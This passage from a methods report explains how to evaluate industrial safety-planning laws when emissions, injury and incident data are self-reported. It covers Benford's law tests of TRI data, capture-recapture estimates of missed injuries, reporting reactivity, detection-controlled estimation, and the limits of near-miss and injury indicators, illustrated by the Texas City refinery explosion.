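It would be better to check self-reports against independent measurements than to assume how accurate they are. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) with concentrations measured at EPA's pollution monitors. They found that large drops in reported emissions were not always matched by similar drops in measured concentrations.

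A mismatch between reported emissions and monitor readings is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that any particular plant misreported. A monitor also picks up emissions from traffic and from small businesses that don't report, and its readings depend on the wind. If a plant accounts for a third of the chemical at a monitor, cutting the plant's emissions by half lowers the reading by only a sixth.

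De Marchi and Hamilton also used a test that needs no monitor near the plant. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit d:

*Share beginning with d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)*

The share is 30.1% for a first digit of 1 and declines to 4.6% for 9. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but needs to grow only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so it spends much longer beginning with a 1 than with a 9. People who invent numbers tend to use the digits too evenly.

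The first digits of a chemical's real emissions need not become steadily less common from 1 to 9, so de Marchi and Hamilton first checked the concentrations measured by monitors. Where those followed the pattern, they expected the reported emissions to follow it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and the researchers concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

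A failed Benford test doesn't show which reports are wrong, or whether they are too high or too low. Honest reports can also fail, because plants that round their estimates to 500 pounds produce too many fives. And the data could pass even if every plant reported exactly half of its emissions, because multiplying every number by the same factor leaves a Benford distribution unchanged.

*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (*Frontiers in Public Health*, 2024) tested total releases at 7,684 sites in areas with declared flood disasters and found that they followed Benford's Law. The mean absolute deviation, which is the average gap between the actual and expected shares of the nine possible first digits, was 0.00345, or about a third of a percentage point. The usual limit for close agreement is 0.006. The article gives it as 0.0006, which its own result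 would fail, but this looks like a misprint. The article takes the result as a sign that the data are free of widespread errors or manipulation.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose 5% of the sites had made up their figures and spread the first digits evenly. The share of figures beginning with 1 would fall from 30.1% to 29.2%, and the tests in the article would probably miss so small a change. Yet a small fraction of sites can account for a large fraction of the pollution. Fifty of about 21,000 facilities produced 31% of all releases in 1999, according to a count cited in the 2004 EPA proceedings.

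The 2024 result does not contradict the earlier one. It adds together all the chemicals at a site, so bad figures for lead could easily go unnoticed among accurate figures for everything else. Mixing many kinds of data also tends to bring the digits closer to Benford's law. An evaluator using the test should apply it to each chemical separately, and to covered and uncovered plants before and after the law.

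In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) compared firms' reports before and after a 2001 EPA rule and found that accuracy improved significantly. The result surprised them because the rule required firms to do more about lead, while the chance of an audit and the expected penalties for misreporting had apparently fallen. They suggest that firms invested in better systems to comply, and that people had become more aware of the risks of lead.

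Part of the change in the digits could also come from new plants, which had to start reporting when the rule lowered the threshold for lead to 100 pounds. Either way, the trend in reported lead across 2001 mixes changes in pollution with changes in reporting, so an evaluator shouldn't read it as a trend in pollution.

### Employer logs and the injury survey

American injury figures have a similar weakness because they depend on what employers record. OSHA requires most employers with more than ten employees to log each recordable injury or illness on Form 300, describe it on Form 301, and post a yearly summary, Form 300A, in the workplace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then surveys a sample of workplaces and bases its national and state estimates on their records.

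*Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff 2008) lists several reasons injuries go unreported. The worker may not tell a supervisor. The person who keeps the log may not know the rules, or may wrongly believe that only injuries eligible for workers' compensation count. Employers may worry that a high rate will attract an inspection. Some injuries come to light after the employer has answered the survey. Workers also have little reason to check the log, because they lose nothing if an injury is missing from it.

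### Estimating the injuries nobody recorded

Boden and Ozonoff estimated the number of missing injuries with capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. A biologist tags some fish, releases them and later takes a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. For injuries, the two catches are the Bureau's survey and workers' compensation claims, and details such as names and injury dates serve as tags by showing which cases appear in both.

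In Wisconsin, for injuries from 1998 to 2001 that kept someone off work for more than three days, the survey found 152,069 cases and the compensation system 176,799. Both had 111,484 of them. The survey therefore caught 63% of the compensation cases. If it caught 63% of all cases, the total is:

*152,069 × 176,799 / 111,484 ≈ 241,000*

The two lists together contain about 217,000 different injuries, so some 24,000 were on neither.

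Boden and Ozonoff estimated that, in six states, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries in the industries covered and workers' compensation missed over 180,000. After adjusting for differences between types of case, they estimated that the survey captured between 51% of injuries (in New Mexico) and 76% (in West Virginia). In a later paper on California, *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden estimated that the survey captured 42 to 49%.

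The method assumes that being on one list makes an injury no more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful, because the same manager may report to both, and an injury that the worker never mentions will rarely reach either. If injuries on one list are more likely to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small. In a sensitivity analysis, Boden and Ozonoff assumed that an injury's odds of being in the compensation data were five times as high if it was also in the survey. Their estimate of the number missed by the survey then rose to more than 610,000.

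Failing to recognise the same injury on both lists has the opposite effect, making the undercount look too large. If the true overlap in Wisconsin were 10% larger, the estimated total would drop to about 219,000 and the survey's share would rise to 69%. Boden tested this in California by counting every disputed match as real, among other changes, and the estimated shares stayed low. The size of the undercount remains uncertain, but it is unlikely to be small.

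The differences between states matter more to an evaluator than the average. Two states with the same true injury rate would appear to differ by 38% if the survey counted 55% of injuries in one, as in Washington, and 76% in the other, as in West Virginia. Giving each state its own baseline removes that gap only if reporting in each state stays the same, and it may not. Boden and Ozonoff cite research showing that laws making it harder to claim workers' compensation cut the survey's count of injuries with days away from work by 10%. If a state tightened its compensation rules in the same year that it passed a planning mandate, the mandate would appear to prevent a tenth of these injuries even if it did nothing.

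An evaluator who can link the two lists can usefully estimate the reporting probability separately for covered and uncovered firms, before and after the law. For their estimates, Boden and Ozonoff needed confidential records from the Bureau and from each state, and they had to exclude industries that the two systems treat differently.

### Breaks in the series

Reported numbers sometimes change because an agency has redefined what it counts. OSHA changed its recordkeeping rules in 2002, and Wiatrowski (2004), in *Occupational injury and illness*, warned that the new injury series was difficult to compare with the old one.

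Changes in how injuries are recorded can greatly affect the reported totals. Friedman and Forst studied the long decline in reported injuries and illnesses and attributed 2 million of a 2.4 million drop, or 83%, to changes in OSHA's recordkeeping rules, according to The Pump Handle (2007), a public health blog. They used a time-series analysis, which looks for shifts in the trend when the rules changed. The 83% could therefore include the effects of anything else that happened at the same time, such as a recession. But even if their estimate were 50% too high, recordkeeping would still account for more than half of the decline.

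A break like this can fall in the middle of an evaluation. OSHA expected its 1992 chemical safety rule to reach its full effect in the sixth to tenth years, and the new recordkeeping rules took effect at the end of that period. Anyone using total injuries to check the forecast would have had to separate the effect of the safety rule from the effect of the recordkeeping change.

A comparison group helps only if the new definition removes the same share of cases from both groups. Suppose it excludes minor injuries that made up 30% of the old count at covered plants and 10% at uncovered ones. With no real change in safety, recorded injuries fall to 70% of their old level at covered plants and 90% at uncovered ones. Since 0.7/0.9 is about 0.78, the law appears to have cut injuries by about 22%.

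The safest approach is to use case records to apply one definition across all years. If the records lack the necessary detail, the evaluator can choose an outcome whose definition the new rules did not change, or use only the years before the change or only those after it.

Changes in reporting rules also create breaks in the TRI data. EPA roughly doubled its chemical list in the mid-1990s, then added industries such as mining and power generation, and in 2000 lowered the reporting thresholds for some persistent chemicals. To deal with the changes in Massachusetts, Bennear restricted her analysis to a core group of chemicals and industries that had been subject to the state's law from the start. Without such a restriction, a plant's reported releases can rise in a year when its pollution fell.

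Access to injury records has also changed. OSHA's *Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2019) withdrew a requirement that certain workplaces submit their Forms 300 and 301 electronically. OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2023) reversed that decision by requiring workplaces with at least 100 employees in designated industries to submit information they already had to keep. This should give evaluators many more individual cases. Unlike the 2002 change, the 2023 rule affects what employers submit, not what they must record, so the definition of a recordable case need not change. Employers may still keep their logs differently once they know the agency will receive them, and the 100-employee minimum leaves out smaller plants.

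### Low injury rates and high death rates

Deaths are much less likely to go unreported than sprains, so death rates offer a rough check on reported injury rates. *States with low non‐fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice‐versa* (Mendeloff and Burns, 2013) compared the two for construction workers and found that states with lower reported injury rates tended to have higher death rates.

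Alabama, Georgia and Louisiana were among the states with few reported injuries and many deaths, while California, Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin were among those with the reverse, the trade magazine EHS Today reported. The states with few reported injuries tended to be in the South and to have lower wages, weaker unions and less generous workers' compensation, according to RAND's 2012 announcement of the study. The death rates came from a separate national census of fatal injuries. Mendeloff and Burns left out deaths from highway crashes, public transport accidents and violence, according to CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, so those deaths do not explain the pattern.

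Underreporting is the obvious explanation, but it would have to be severe. Boden and Ozonoff found that the survey missed between 35 and 45% of eligible injuries in Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin, which all had high reported injury rates. If underreporting explains the pattern, the survey probably misses even more in the South. But better benefits may also lead workers to take time off for injuries they would otherwise work through, which would raise the count even if safety and the honesty of reporting stayed the same. And falls from roofs may have different causes from strained backs, so a state could really be good at preventing one and bad at preventing the other.

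An evaluator who compares states in a single year could reach opposite conclusions about the same safety law, depending on whether the outcome is injuries or deaths. Following each state over time removes the permanent differences between states, but deaths still help check the result. If reported injuries fall by 30% after a law and deaths don't change, there may be a reporting problem. But this check is weak when there are few deaths. A state that goes from 40 construction deaths a year to 38 could have had a true fall of 30% or no fall.

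## Separating fewer accidents from changed reporting

A planning mandate can change how many accidents firms report as well as how many they have. It makes managers look for hazards, train staff to notice trouble and write down what goes wrong, so more accidents are recorded. If the mandate comes with fines, firms may also leave some accidents unreported. When the law itself changes the probability that an accident is reported, the change is called reporting reactivity, and difference-in-differences cannot remove it.

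### Two changes in one number

*Recorded events = true events × reporting probability*

Suppose a planning law cuts incidents at covered plants from 100 a year to 80. Staff also get better at spotting incidents, so the share they report rises from 40% to 60%. Recorded incidents then rise from 40 (100 × 0.4) to 48 (80 × 0.6), a 20% increase, even though the law prevented a fifth of the incidents.

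Suppose the legislature fines plants for every incident they report. Staff stop discussing mistakes, incidents rise from 100 to 110, and the probability that an incident is reported drops from 40% to 30%. Recorded incidents fall from 40 to 33, so the law appears to have cut incidents by 17.5% when they actually rose by 10%.

An evaluator can't work out the number of incidents from the register alone, since 48 records could mean 60 incidents with 80% reported or 120 with 40% reported. But the evaluator can calculate how much reporting would have to change to overturn a result. If records fall by 30%, for example, a drop in the reporting probability from 60% to 42% would explain the whole decline.

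Washington State University's *Accident Under Reporting and Safety Climate* distinguishes workers who don't tell their employer about an injury from employers who don't tell the authority. If workers report 60% of injuries and employers pass on two-thirds of those reports, the authority learns of 40% of injuries. Training that gets workers to report 90% would raise this to 60%, even if employers still passed on two-thirds. A law could also make workers more willing to report injuries and employers less willing to pass those reports on.

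### Better-led hospital units recorded more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators reviewed charts, visited the units and collected confidential reports from staff to find errors that had harmed patients or could have. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their teams, and 159 replied.

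The investigators detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, and the better-led units had more of them. The error rate correlated at 0.74 with staff ratings of their nurse manager's coaching and at 0.76 with their ratings of their unit's performance. The pattern held after Edmondson adjusted for how ill the patients were.

Several signs suggest that the difference lay in reporting. Errors found only through voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that chart review also found. Harmful drug reactions that involved no mistake, which staff had less reason to hide, showed no relationship with leadership. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error data nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking was close to the ranking by errors.

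With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledges that her data cannot separate actual errors from detected ones, so we don't know whether the better-led units were safer. But an evaluator who treated recorded errors as actual errors would have concluded that good leadership made patients less safe.

In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson attributes such differences to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and not to the whole organisation's culture. If that is also true of factories, a single correction for a company's underreporting will be wrong for many of its sites.

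### Safety climate on a building site

Tahira Probst and two colleagues found a similar pattern among 37 contractors, with about 2,400 workers, who were building a semiconductor factory. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) describes how Probst's team compared the contractors' OSHA logs with reports to the factory owner's insurance program for the project. The team also measured each contractor's safety climate, meaning how workers saw its safety policies and practices. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* reports that 81% of eligible injuries went unreported at contractors with a poor climate, compared with 47% at those with a good one.

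The reporting probability was therefore 19% in one group and 53% in the other. If a law moved a contractor from the first group to the second without preventing any injuries, the contractor's logged injuries would rise to 2.8 times their old level. The law would have to prevent 64% of injuries to keep the logged number unchanged. However, these figures come from comparing different firms, and changing one firm's climate might affect its reporting much less.

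Later surveys had similar results. *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations and found that supervisors' enforcement of safety predicted underreporting more consistently than the organisation's safety climate did. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, a safety climate one standard deviation better was associated with a 23% lower prevalence of underreporting. Both studies measure climate by asking employees, whose answers may partly reflect how they feel about their job in general.

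### Why workers and employers stay quiet

Most unreported injuries may be minor. Moore and colleagues surveyed 135 plumbers and pipefitters, and 36 of them had at some point failed to report a work injury. Of those 36, 72% said an injury had been too small to report. But 25% feared they wouldn't be hired again if they filed a claim, and 14% wanted the bonus for having no lost work time.

Such bonuses may also suppress reports of more serious injuries. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (Pransky and colleagues, 1999) examined these bonuses in manufacturing. According to Moore and colleagues, 30% of the workers in that study said an injury had led to lost time or restricted work, but the official log listed an injury for only 5%.

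Fear of punishment can discourage both workers and employers from reporting injuries. Workforce's *Federal Study Points to Widespread Underreporting of Injuries on the Job* (2009) reports that 67% of occupational health practitioners in a US government study had seen workers who feared discipline or dismissal for reporting an injury. According to *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, Korean workplaces underreport injuries largely to avoid penalties and higher insurance costs.

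*Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010) describes two incidents that managers at a French chemical plant failed to report to the French inspectorate, although the law required it. In each case an agitator in a reaction vessel stopped, once because of a power cut and once because of a software fault, and the reaction ran out of control. A catch tank and a gas scrubber contained nearly everything. The plant recorded both incidents internally and informed its American parent company.

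The managers knew the law well. The safety manager said that reporting such events to outsiders was not part of the company's culture, and the parent company's standards required only internal reports. The manager also mentioned a sister plant that had reported an incident and been forced to suspend production. That happened after this plant's own incidents, so it cannot have been the original reason for not reporting. Etienne thinks the managers were also protecting the plant's reputation, and that the penalty for not reporting, a fine of at least €1,500, hardly mattered to them.

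The inspectorate regarded this as a model plant, and a senior inspector praised its transparency. It had received no formal notices in 15 years and had no recorded incidents in about 20. An evaluator using official records would have counted it as accident-free.

To see how other plants might behave, Etienne sent a questionnaire to all 240 French chemical plants in the same high-hazard class. About a third replied. Only 7.9% of them said they would report an incident immediately, while 86.8% would assess it first and then decide whether to report it. Assessing first gives managers a lot of discretion, though it isn't the same as hiding an incident.

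Plants seem to use their discretion over reporting mainly for incidents that nobody outside can see. Of the 135 chemical industry events in the French national database for 2006, 108 were very likely visible to outsiders because they involved, for instance, a fire or dead fish. Suppose that only half of all incidents were visible and that plants reported all the visible ones. There would then have been another 108 invisible incidents, of which plants reported 27, or 25%. A law that raised this share to 50% would increase the number of recorded incidents by 20% without any change in safety.

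### Closer monitoring and reported pollution

Reported pollution can respond in the same way. In *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper that preceded her study with Kapon, Bui (2011) followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003. She separated state programs that made it cheaper to prevent pollution from those that helped regulators monitor it.

In states that adopted programs early, filing fees led plants to report more releases. Bui suggests that plants expecting more scrutiny preferred over-reporting because regulators were less likely to penalise it than under-reporting. Penalties for failing to report had no clear effect on total releases, but they lowered reported releases of chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act and of those in the 33/50 Program, which regulators could check more easily.

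This fits reporting reactivity, but the evidence is fairly weak. The result for filing fees comes from early-adopting states, which have very little pre-adoption data. Tighter federal air pollution rules could have affected the result for Clean Air Act chemicals. Releases of the 33/50 chemicals outside the Act averaged only 92 pounds per plant per year, out of total releases of about 252,000 pounds.

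If a planning law reduces reported releases only for chemicals that regulators can't check, the evaluator should suspect that plants have changed their reports rather than their pollution.

### Detection-controlled estimation

Detection-controlled estimation tries to estimate the two parts of the identity together. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed it around 1990, and researchers have since used it to study tax evasion, pollution violations and medical diagnosis. Jablonowski and Tolle, in *The Impacts of Supervisor Attributes and Supervision-Related Policies on Safety*, applied it to nine of Shell's onshore drilling rigs in the US over about 22 months. They treated each well as one observation, and their method works as follows:

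1. Write an equation for occurrence. The number of incidents at a well follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, which depends on factors such as the number of drilling days.
2. Write an equation for reporting. If there were any incidents, the crew reports them with probability π, which depends on factors such as who was in charge.
3. Combine the two. A record of k incidents requires that k incidents happened and that the crew reported them. A blank record means either that nothing happened or that the crew didn't report it:

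   *P(k on record) = π × P(k incidents), for k of 1 or more*

   *P(blank) = e^(−λ) + (1 − e^(−λ)) × (1 − π)*

4. Find the coefficients in both equations that make the actual records most likely.
5. Calculate how likely each blank record is to hide an incident, by dividing the second term of P(blank) by the whole.

If λ = 0.5 and π = 0.7, for example, P(blank) is 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.3, or about 0.72, and in 16% of the cases with a blank record, an incident occurred but was not reported.

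#### Variables that belong in only one equation

A law can affect both occurrence and reporting, so it belongs in both equations. To separate its two effects, the evaluator needs another variable that affects reporting but not occurrence. One example would be whether a plant has an on-site clinic that records all injuries but does nothing to prevent them.

| Recorded injuries | Before the law | After the law |
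|---|---|---|
| Plants with a clinic | 100 | 80 |
| Plants without a clinic | 40 | 48 |

At the plants with a clinic, the law cut injuries by 20%. If the other plants had the same number of true injuries, the probability that an injury there was reported rose from 40% to 60%. This estimate is valid only if the two sets of plants are otherwise alike and the law reduced injuries equally at both. If the clinic's nurse persuades workers to wear goggles, the clinic also prevents injuries, and the comparison no longer isolates reporting.

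Hot weather may cause accidents without affecting who reports them, so it belongs only in the occurrence equation. Including it makes that equation more accurate, but can't by itself separate the law's effect on accidents from its effect on reporting. A heatwave that causes 10% more accidents raises the number of recorded accidents by 10% whether plants report 40% of them or 60%.

#### Where the method breaks down

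Jablonowski and Tolle found that wells with more foremen had fewer incidents, and that those incidents were more likely to be reported. An ordinary regression on the records could miss this pattern because the two effects partly cancel out. They estimated that, on average, there was a 7% chance that an incident had occurred when none was recorded, and concluded that underreporting was not a significant problem on these rigs.

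However, the incidents missing from 7% of blank records could be a large share of all incidents. In Jablonowski and Tolle's own example, 14 of 100 observations involve an incident, and 10 of those incidents are recorded. The 4 unrecorded incidents account for only 4% of the 90 blank records but 29% of all incidents.

A bigger problem is Jablonowski and Tolle's assumption that a crew reports either all of a well's incidents or none. Suppose wells average one incident each and crews report each incident with probability one half, independently of the others. The records then follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5, just as they would if there were half as many incidents and crews reported them all. Without a variable that affects only reporting, fitting the model would give an estimate of perfect reporting. Jablonowski and Tolle left out partial reporting because it seemed to require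 an infinite number of terms. In this simple version, those terms add up to a Poisson distribution with mean λπ, where λ is the average number of incidents per well and π is the probability that a crew reports each one. The real difficulty is that the records depend only on the product of λ and π.

The estimates are also unstable. In one version of the model, one foreman was significantly less likely to report incidents. In another, he seemed more likely to report them, but the difference was not significant. Some versions produced no estimate. The outcome measure also counted fires, injuries, near misses and unsafe acts equally, although a crew is surely more likely to report a fire than an unsafe act. Counting only serious accidents would avoid mixing these events but leave far fewer of them for estimating two equations.

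### Severe accidents and the severity ratio

The simplest check is to look at events too severe to hide. Etienne cites two British reviews that found underreporting of most kinds of events, but not of deaths. A change in recorded deaths should therefore be close to the true change, though there are often too few deaths to detect a change.

Evaluators can also compare minor reports with severe ones. The table adds severe accidents to the example at the start of this section.

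| | Before the law | After, with better reporting | After, with suppressed reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents, true number | 100 | 80 | 110 |
| Minor incidents on record | 40 | 48 | 33 |
| Severe accidents, all on record | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Minor records per severe accident | 4 | 6 | 3 |

If the law changes minor and severe events by the same percentage, the ratio of minor to severe records should stay at 4 unless reporting changes. A rise to 6 suggests that the reporting rate for minor incidents has risen by 50%. Dividing the 48 minor records by 1.5 gives 32, which is 20% less than the original 40 and matches the true reduction.

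But severe accidents also fell by 20%, from 10 to 8, and the correction always reproduces that change, so it adds no precision. With counts this small, the 95% interval for the change in the ratio runs from roughly a halving to a quadrupling. The ratio is more useful as a sign that reporting may have changed than as a way to correct the estimate.

A higher ratio can also mean that plants have become better at containing accidents. At the French plant, the catch tank and scrubber kept a potentially large toxic release small. If a planning law led more plants to install such equipment, severe accidents would fall and minor ones would rise, even if reporting stayed the same.

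### Outside records and random audits

Insurance claims and hospital records can show whether a firm's log has become more complete. Moore and colleagues report that among the 433 companies that built Denver's airport, the injury rate based on workers' compensation claims was twice the official rate for that industry and place. Galizzi, Miesmaa and colleagues, in *Injured Workers' Underreporting in the Health Care Industry*, found that the OSHA logs of four health care facilities accounted for only a third of the compensation records.

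The evaluator can calculate what share of the injuries in the outside records also appear in the firm's log, before and after the law. If the share rises from 40% to 60% at covered firms but stays at 40% at uncovered ones, the law has probably changed reporting. Unlike capture-recapture, this check doesn't require an estimate of the total number of injuries. The evaluator should use the same records and matching rules throughout, since *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, found that estimates of underreporting vary with the method.

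Outside records also have gaps. In Galizzi and colleagues' survey, only 45% of injured workers had a compensation claim. A worker who fears losing a job may neither tell the employer nor file a claim. The injury is then missing from both records, so the log may look more complete than it is when compared with claims. Hospital records depend less on the employer, but they cover only injuries that need treatment and may omit where the injury happened.

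Audits can find events that were never reached an outside body. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, independent reviewers found about 1,000 medication errors for every one that staff reported, according to *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*. At the French chemical plant, both incidents were in an internal register that inspectors had the right to read, and the plant had replaced the damaged parts. An auditor who checked the register and the repair orders would probably have found both incidents. Auditors can't find events that nobody noticed, which is a reason to plant test events where possible.

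The evaluator should choose the plants to audit at random, because inspectors tend to visit plants they already suspect. The audits also have to begin before the law takes effect, or there will be no earlier reporting probability to compare with the later one. Since a plant may report more once auditors have visited, each round should use a new sample.

Even a good audit program needs many incidents to measure a change in reporting precisely. Suppose reporting rises from 40% to 60%, as in the first example, and the register is so large that chance variation in the number of records hardly matters. If the law cut incidents by 20%, auditors would need to find about 340 incidents from before the law and another 340 from after it, and check how many were in the register, to have an 80% chance of detecting the cut.

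## Using near misses and leading indicators in place of catastrophes

When catastrophes are too rare to count, an evaluator can use a surrogate outcome, a more common problem that is expected to rise and fall with them, such as small leaks, near misses or overdue repairs. Surrogates occur often enough to give a study reasonable statistical power, and an evaluator can sometimes rule out a change in how plants report them. It is harder to infer from a fall in near misses how the risk of catastrophe has changed.

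Safety engineers distinguish between lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as fires. A leading indicator measures how well a plant maintains its protections, for instance by the share of relief valves it tests on time. Near misses can be either, according to *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. If an alarm stops a tank from overflowing, the event is lagging because something has already gone wrong, and leading because it warns of future harm.

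### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In 1931 he claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, also at an insurer, used a much larger set of accidents and estimated that for every serious injury there were 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Many companies concluded that reducing the less serious events would reduce serious injuries in proportion.

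British data give a reason to doubt this. Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce figures for about 1,200 high-hazard sites, which must report major accidents and "dangerous occurrences" such as leaks, small fires and burst pipes.

| | 1999/00 | 2000/01 | 2001/02 | 2002/03 | 2003/04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Dangerous occurrences | 177 | 137 | 179 | 155 | 152 |
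| Occurrences per major accident | 18 | 34 | 45 | 78 | 152 |

An evaluator using dangerous occurrences as a surrogate for major accidents would have reported a fall of 14%, while major accidents fell by 90%. There were only 21 major accidents in all, but if the underlying rate had been constant, yearly counts this uneven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The reporting rules were new in 1999, so sites may have classified accidents differently in the first year.

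Other evidence is more favourable. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments over 13 years and found that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death. Minor and major accidents could also plausibly share a cause, because managers who neglect one kind of safety may neglect others. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a restructuring at DuPont in the 1980s, when workers got the impression that safety mattered less. In one department, injuries that kept someone off work rose from one or two a year to ten in six months. They suspect that the same change made major accidents more likely, but have no data on this.

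These findings are compatible if the ratio is fairly stable for one type of accident but differs between types. Linda Bellamy (2015) found something like this in Dutch accident records, where the ratio depended on the hazard. Suppose a plant has 100 minor injuries a year, 90 from slips and 10 from small chemical leaks, and only the leaks could lead to an explosion. A campaign that halves the injuries from slips will cut minor injuries by 45% without changing the risk of an explosion.

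### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), sixteen minutes before the explosion the liquid was 158 feet deep, while the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. It shot out of the top and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Many of the victims were in or near work trailers close to the stack.

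BP had been doing well on the safety figures it watched most closely, its personal injury rates. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, investigated safety at all five of the company's American refineries and found that BP had mistaken a substantial reduction in injuries for evidence that its process safety was acceptable.

Regulators had relied on the same indicator. CBS News reported that the Chemical Safety Board criticised OSHA for focusing its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates rather than on preventing rare catastrophes. OSHA had done only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, although several fatal accidents had happened there over 30 years.

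The sociologist Andrew Hopkins had already made this argument about a 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which also had an excellent injury record. Rosenthal and colleagues quote him as saying that injury rates measure how well a company manages minor hazards but not major ones. This is because often only one precaution, such as training, prevents a fall, so lapses soon cause injuries. But an explosion usually requires several barriers to fail, and the first failures may have no visible effect. The National Academies therefore recommend metrics for every barrier.

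### Injury rates and chemical accidents at 1,086 plants

Texas City and Longford became famous because they exploded. Plants with equally low injury rates and no explosion are rarely the subject of reports, so we can't infer from these two cases whether a low injury rate usually indicates a low risk of explosion.

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in _Linking OII and RMP*Info Data_, tested this by matching 1,086 American facilities' injury rates for 1996–2000 with the chemical accidents they reported to EPA. At first sight, serious accidents were associated with lower injury rates. Facilities that had a serious accident averaged 2.62 injuries per 100 workers a year, while the others averaged 3.46. An accident counted as serious if it caused a death, an evacuation, sheltering in place, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

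The type of plant explained this, since poultry processors have many injuries but few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have the reverse. Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each facility a hazard score. For each chemical, they counted how many times the threshold for EPA's program must be doubled to reach the amount on site, then added up the counts. For example, 80,000 pounds of a chemical with a 10,000-pound threshold adds 3 to the score, because 10,000 doubled three times is 80,000.

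Among facilities with similar scores, injury rates had no statistically significant relationship with accidents. Facilities with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers seemed more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt someone, but this could have been chance (p = 0.14). Elliott and colleagues found no support for treating a low injury rate as a sign of low accident risk, and only limited support for treating a high rate as a warning.

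The study could have missed a moderate relationship. Only 95 facilities had an accident that injured someone, and only 53 had one of the serious accidents. If we split the facilities in half by injury rate, the study would have 80% power only if about 1.8 times as many facilities in the high-injury half as in the other half had an injury-causing accident, or about 2.2 times as many for serious accidents. Underreported injuries would also make any relationship harder to detect. Even so, an evaluator using total injuries as a surrogate has to show that they are related to catastrophes, and the largest direct test here did not find that they were.

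### The four tiers of API RP 754

After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and the United Steelworkers union develop a standard set of process safety indicators, according to the board's *Status Change Summary*. API published the standard, RP 754, in 2010 and the third edition in 2021. The standard has four tiers.

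| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | A fire causing $100,000 of damage; 500 kg of flammable gas escaping outdoors within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A fire causing $2,500 of damage; 50 kg of flammable gas |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A near miss in which a shutdown system has to act |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Results of safety audits; inspections completed on time |

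The first two tiers are lagging indicators. The third and fourth are closer to leading indicators, although CCPS says there is no sharp line between the two types.

The standard excludes the injuries that misled BP. If a worker falls off a ladder next to a reactor, that is not a process safety event unless a release caused the fall. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) defines the rate as:

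*Tier 1 rate = (Tier 1 events / total work hours) × 200,000*

The 200,000 hours are roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. API chose work hours partly because companies already have the figures, but work hours are a poor denominator for evaluating a planning mandate. If the law leads a plant to hire 10% more staff to inspect equipment and write plans, its rate will fall by 9% even if it has the same number of releases. An evaluator can avoid this by using events per facility-year.

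The American Petroleum Institute (API) also revised the thresholds for the first two tiers in 2016, so there is a break in the series. Access is a bigger obstacle. API's *Recommended Practice 754* page describes the first two tiers as suitable for public reporting and the other two as intended for use inside a facility, so the most plentiful data are the hardest for outsiders to get.

### Do process safety indicators predict major accidents?

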